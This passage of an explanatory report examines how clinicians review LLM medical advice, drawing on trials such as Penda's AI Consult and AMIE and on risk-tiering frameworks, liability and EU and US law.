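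The Penda data suggest the opposite, at least over a few weeks. At the start of the 2025 study, AI Consult's first check of the notes produced a red alert in about 45% of visits. By the end, the rate had fallen to 35% for officers who could see the alerts but stayed at 45% to 50% for those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that the officers had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

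The officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, such as always entering the vital signs. Some of that is good practice. But they had AI Consult throughout the study and knew it would check their notes. To test for skill loss, researchers would have to take the tool away after months of use and compare the officers' decisions with those of colleagues who had never had it.

### How many harmful errors remain?

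The number of harmful recommendations that get past a clinician depends on how often the model makes them and how often the clinician stops them:

errors that remain = consultations × share with harmful advice × (1 − share that clinicians stop)

In the 2024 Penda review, the model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits and officers stopped 42% of it. At those rates, about 460 of every 10,000 consultations would end with harmful advice in the notes. The figures below are illustrative.

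| Harmful errors that remain per 10,000 consultations | Clinicians stop 40% | Clinicians stop 80% | Clinicians stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice in 8% of consultations | 480 | 160 | 40 |
| Harmful advice in 1% | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful advice in 0.1% | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

To keep such errors to no more than 10 per 10,000 consultations, a hospital's clinicians would need to stop almost 99% of harmful advice if the model gave it in 8% of consultations, and 90% if the model gave it in 1%. None of the trials suggests that clinicians come close to either figure.

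The two rates may be linked, although the table treats them as independent. Suppose a new model reduces harmful advice from 8% to 2%, and clinicians come to trust it so much that they stop only 20% of the errors instead of 80%. The number of errors that get through would still be 160 per 10,000. The new model would save clinicians some work but leave patients no safer from its errors.

The kind of error matters as well. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the tests of treatment advice. If a clinician notices 80% of harmful statements but only 30% of harmful omissions, and four-fifths of the errors are omissions, the overall share stopped is

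0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

A trial that planted only wrong statements would have measured 80%.

These calculations leave out the errors that a model prevents. In the Penda review, the model's advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits (about 800 per 10,000), while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 (about 460 per 10,000). This favours the tool only if the two kinds of error are about equally serious, since one missed haemorrhage could do more harm than many wrong doses of cough medicine.

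## What should human review of a model's clinical advice consist of?

In the Penda clinics, officers stopped 42% of the harmful recommendations they received. To do much better than that, a reviewer needs access to the patient or the original record, an independent judgement to compare with the advice, and enough time and authority to reject it.

Access to the original messages and to the patient matters because careful reading of a summary can't recover a fact it leaves out. Suppose an LLM summarises messages from two women as "headache since yesterday, no fever". One woman's pain built up over an afternoon, while the other's peaked within seconds. A doctor who reads only the summaries has no reason to treat them differently. The original messages would show the difference unless the second woman never mentioned the sudden onset, in which case someone has to ask her.

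*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a real omission of this kind. A Google model interviewed an actor playing a patient, then left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its notes. It then wrote that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely, which would make sense for a patient without that pain. The reviewing physician could find the mistake only by reading the interview transcript.

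Even the patient's full record may not be enough to check a model's advice. Stummer, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned by design* that family doctors know many things about their patients that nobody has written down. A doctor can spot a statement from the model that contradicts this knowledge, but not one that fills a gap with something the doctor can't check.

Reviewers also run out of time. In Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study of AMIE, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Stummer and colleagues cite a Swedish evaluation of software that drafts medical notes, in which 138,196 of 236,153 notes had no recorded editing time. Some doctors may have edited those notes elsewhere, but nobody can tell how many went into the record unread.

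An independent judgement helps to evaluate the model as well as catch its errors. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the software's list in 84.2% of 102,059 virtual visits. The clinicians had already seen the list, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had recorded their own diagnosis first.

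### Should the clinician or the model go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Before answering, one group read the diagnoses and next steps that the model proposed. The other group wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the model along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the model could produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

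Physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the model's advice and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the advice first averaged 85%, and the model alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This doesn't show that the model should go first in practice. The model was more accurate than the physicians, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors in the model's advice, so the trial can't show which order helps physicians catch bad advice. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes before the physician has formed a view, as an earlier study in radiology found.

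The clinician-first order had a different problem, because the physician's answers influenced the model even though its instructions told it to disregard them. A model that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use as a second opinion, particularly when those diagnoses are wrong. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of model-first cases.

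Software could avoid both problems by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded their own. This would probably add little time, since cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the model did. Someone would still need to check the facts when comparing the two answers. One physician in the trial noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever, although the case recorded a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual threshold.

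Some doctors already use LLMs to check a view they have formed themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainees in German general practice, nine of whom worked this way. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three others said an LLM's answers had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. These are the doctors' own accounts, so they can't show how often the checking works.

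### Alerts only when the model disagrees

A clinic can save its staff time by having the model interrupt them only when it finds a problem, as Penda's AI Consult does. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the notes. Penda also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models, because advice that arrives after the decision is seldom useful.

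The hardest choice was how serious a problem should be to trigger a red alert. In early tests, the software interrupted officers so often about missing details in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the standard. The figures below illustrate how a less sensitive alarm can prevent more errors if officers take alerts more seriously when they are rare. They are based on 1,000 hypothetical visits, 100 of which contain a serious error.

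| Illustrative figures | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that trigger an alert | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 270 | 18 |
| Share of correct alerts that officers act on | 25% | 80% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 40 |

The strict alarm misses half the errors but corrects twice as many. However, officers may take its silence as approval. The model checks only the notes, so if an officer doesn't write down that a headache was sudden, the model may find nothing wrong. Penda partly solved this by making missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but that works only for facts that someone decided in advance to require.

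### The model takes the history and a physician approves the plan

Vedadi and colleagues tested a design that gives the model more of the work. Their system, guardrailed AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment. A second program checks each message and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. The system then drafts a note with the patient's account, any measurements, possible diagnoses and a plan, along with a message to the patient. A physician later reads the draft alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks to see the patient.

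The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know the source of each draft.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
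| Correct first diagnosis, as scored by an LLM | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE did best, but the physicians' review added little. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent evaluators thought the physician had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. However, the physicians consistently corrected statements that AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up plans.

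The reviewers had no training in the task, and they said the system gave them too little freedom to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. AMIE's drafts also left less room for improvement than the others. The comparison with human interviewers is even weaker, because doctors don't normally avoid mentioning what might be wrong while they take a history. The result still suggests that a physician who reads a good draft after the interview may contribute little beyond removing false statements.

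Reviewing a draft took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. The Boston study used a safer arrangement that saves little of a physician's time, because a physician watched every conversation live and spoke to the patient afterwards. One physician corrected AMIE when it described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. Another asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency.

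*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies that also supports keeping the clinician involved throughout. It reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the software's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

### Checking one prescription

A reviewer who suspects that a model has misunderstood the patient can test this directly. A case that Qi and Pan (2026) wrote for *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* can serve as an example. Mr Wang is 68 and has type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and an occasional irregular heartbeat. He left hospital a week ago after his heart failure suddenly worsened. He takes furosemide, which removes excess fluid, as well as an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker and warfarin. His eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is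 62.

Suppose an LLM recommends adding an SGLT2 inhibitor. These drugs make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine and reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. The advice is reasonable for Mr Wang but, as with warfarin and the head scan, it could be based only on a common association between words.

The reviewer should start by confirming the timeline. The case gives no date for the eGFR of 62. If the hospital measured it before adjusting Mr Wang's furosemide, his kidney function may have changed since. The order of events also affects what a later result means. Kidney function often dips slightly after a patient starts an SGLT2 inhibitor, so a fall from 62 to 55 two weeks after the first tablet could be an expected effect, but the same fall before the first tablet would need another explanation, such as too much furosemide. The reviewer can ask the model to list the events with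 dates, then check the list against the record.

Next, the reviewer can run a perturbation test by changing a decisive fact and submitting the case again in a new conversation. If Mr Wang had type 1 diabetes, an SGLT2 inhibitor would carry a much higher risk of ketoacidosis, and the model should normally advise against it. An eGFR of 15 should also affect its advice. Listing his drugs in a different order should make no difference.

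The reviewer can also ask the model what finding would reverse its advice. A useful answer names something a doctor can look up, such as a previous episode of ketoacidosis or an operation next week, before which patients normally stop the drug. The doctor then checks whether it applies to Mr Wang, which can reveal a fact the model never had. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so the reviewer should add the finding to the case and see whether the advice changes.

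These checks correspond to parts of a patient model: the order of events, the effect of each fact on the decision, and the conditions that would make the treatment harmful. A model can pass them for Mr Wang and still fail with the next patient. None of the trials described here tested them as a routine for reviewers, and Qi and Pan ran each model only once on the original case. The checks also take several minutes, so a hospital might reserve them for dangerous drugs or have software resubmit the altered cases.

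### Looking for errors across many patients

Some faults are too rare for any single reviewer to notice. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose capability-based monitoring, in which a hospital groups its checks by what the model does, such as summarising or translating, instead of by product. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally omits something, and the hospital can tell only from the combined reports that this happens when the input is too long.

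Pooling reports from several tools helps because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger samples. Suppose each of three tools normally produces 20 reported omissions a month, and this month each produces 28. For one tool, a total that high would occur by chance about once in 20 months. For all three together, a total of 84 or more, compared with the usual 60, would occur by chance about once in 500 months.

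Kellogg and colleagues suggest having other LLMs screen the outputs and send flagged ones to people. They acknowledge that the screening models need checking too, and that the riskiest uses will probably still need separate human oversight. Their paper illustrates the framework but doesn't test it in a hospital. The framework can find a recurring fault, but usually only after the fault has affected some patients.

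Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, propose deciding in advance how much review each use needs. They sort tasks in intensive care by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and how much judgement a clinician needs to use the output safely:

- Low risk: drafting discharge summaries, teaching materials and records of family meetings. A clinician checks the draft.
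- Moderate risk: interpreting guidelines, preparing checklists and summarising complex patients for ward rounds. The output may inform a clinician's reasoning but not directly determine treatment.
- High risk: drug doses, ventilator settings, triage, predicting survival and end-of-life decisions. Staff shouldn't use general-purpose LLMs for these outside supervised research or pilot projects.

Six specialists agreed on these categories after reviewing literature published up to January 2025. They say that nobody has tested the framework prospectively and call it a starting point for research.

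The low-risk category may be too broad. Stummer and colleagues argue that drafting documents is low-risk only if a clinician really reads the draft, because an error in the record can affect every later visit. If a discharge summary omits warfarin, the error is hard to notice, and the next doctor may use the summary to choose a drug. A summary that will guide treatment probably belongs in a higher-risk category under Devanand and colleagues' criteria.

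### The case against reviewing every answer

Some researchers doubt that clinicians should review every case. The trials of automation bias suggest that people are poor at watching for rare errors. People also reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. On one measure, an AI model outperformed 78% of them, yet its advice didn't improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", or giving the advice too little weight.

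That study tested an imaging model, but there is similar evidence about LLMs. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, participants solved 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with feedback from an LLM and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone solved 77.1%, so leaving the final answer to the clinicians lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, physicians considered most of the officers' decisions about red-alert advice unjustified, although the advice was usually sound.

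Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Whether this works depends on the AI's confidence. In this illustration, a model diagnoses 86 of 100 patients correctly. It is confident about 70 of the 100, and clinicians diagnose the other 30 without it.

| Correct diagnoses (illustrative) | Confidence identifies the easy cases | Confidence is uninformative |
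|---|---|---|
| Model, on the 70 confident cases | 68 | 60 |
| Clinicians, on the other 30 | 22 | 22 |
| Total out of 100 | 90 | 82 |

Dividing cases between the model and clinicians according to the model's confidence gives better results than the model alone if that confidence predicts whether its answers are right. Otherwise the results are worse, because clinicians take over cases that the model would mostly have got right. LLMs' stated confidence has been nearly useless on some medical tasks, so a hospital would have to test it on its own patients before dividing cases this way.

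Several sources want clinicians to keep the decision. In Dreher and colleagues' study, 14 of the 17 trainees said it should remain with the physician. Marc Succi, who helped lead the study of 21 models on staged cases, told Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that physicians must actively question the output and can't just "rubber-stamp" it. Succi was comfortable with using AI for notes and billing but urged much more caution when ordering tests and drugs. Devanand and colleagues add that decisions such as when to end treatment require ethical judgement as well as medical knowledge.

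A stronger reply is that most of the evidence against review comes from tests in which the clinician had no more information than the model. The radiologists judged images, the kidney specialists read written cases, and AMIE's reviewers read a transcript. There, a reviewer can contribute only knowledge and reasoning, and a good model may have more knowledge. A doctor at the bedside can also see that the patient is getting worse, or learn that he stopped his tablets last week. The Kenyan officers are an exception because they saw their patients, but the physicians who judged their decisions had only the records and may have underrated some of those decisions.

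This supports case-by-case review mainly when the reviewer can examine or question the patient. It gives much less support to having a tired doctor approve a queue of drafts. For routine tasks where a model has proved more accurate and errors are easy to reverse, doctors could make better use of their time by checking a random sample and following up on outcomes.

### What the law requires, and who is liable

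Under American law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software for health professionals can be exempt only if it is meant to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026.

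An LLM can list the facts and guidelines that support its advice, but this list has the same limits as its other explanations. A legal right to inspect the basis of a recommendation is therefore not enough for proper review.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act doesn't specify how long a doctor should have for each case.

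Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028, so a hospital needs to check whether that change has become law.

Neither set of rules settles who is liable when a patient is harmed. Stummer and colleagues warn that family doctors are exposed to liability for made-up content in the records they sign. Succi treats review as a question of how much liability a physician is willing to accept, and compares it to signing a trainee's notes. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system so that the reviewing physician remains accountable for the decision. It is less clear how a court would divide responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The answer may depend on the country and on whether the doctor had a realistic chance to find the error.
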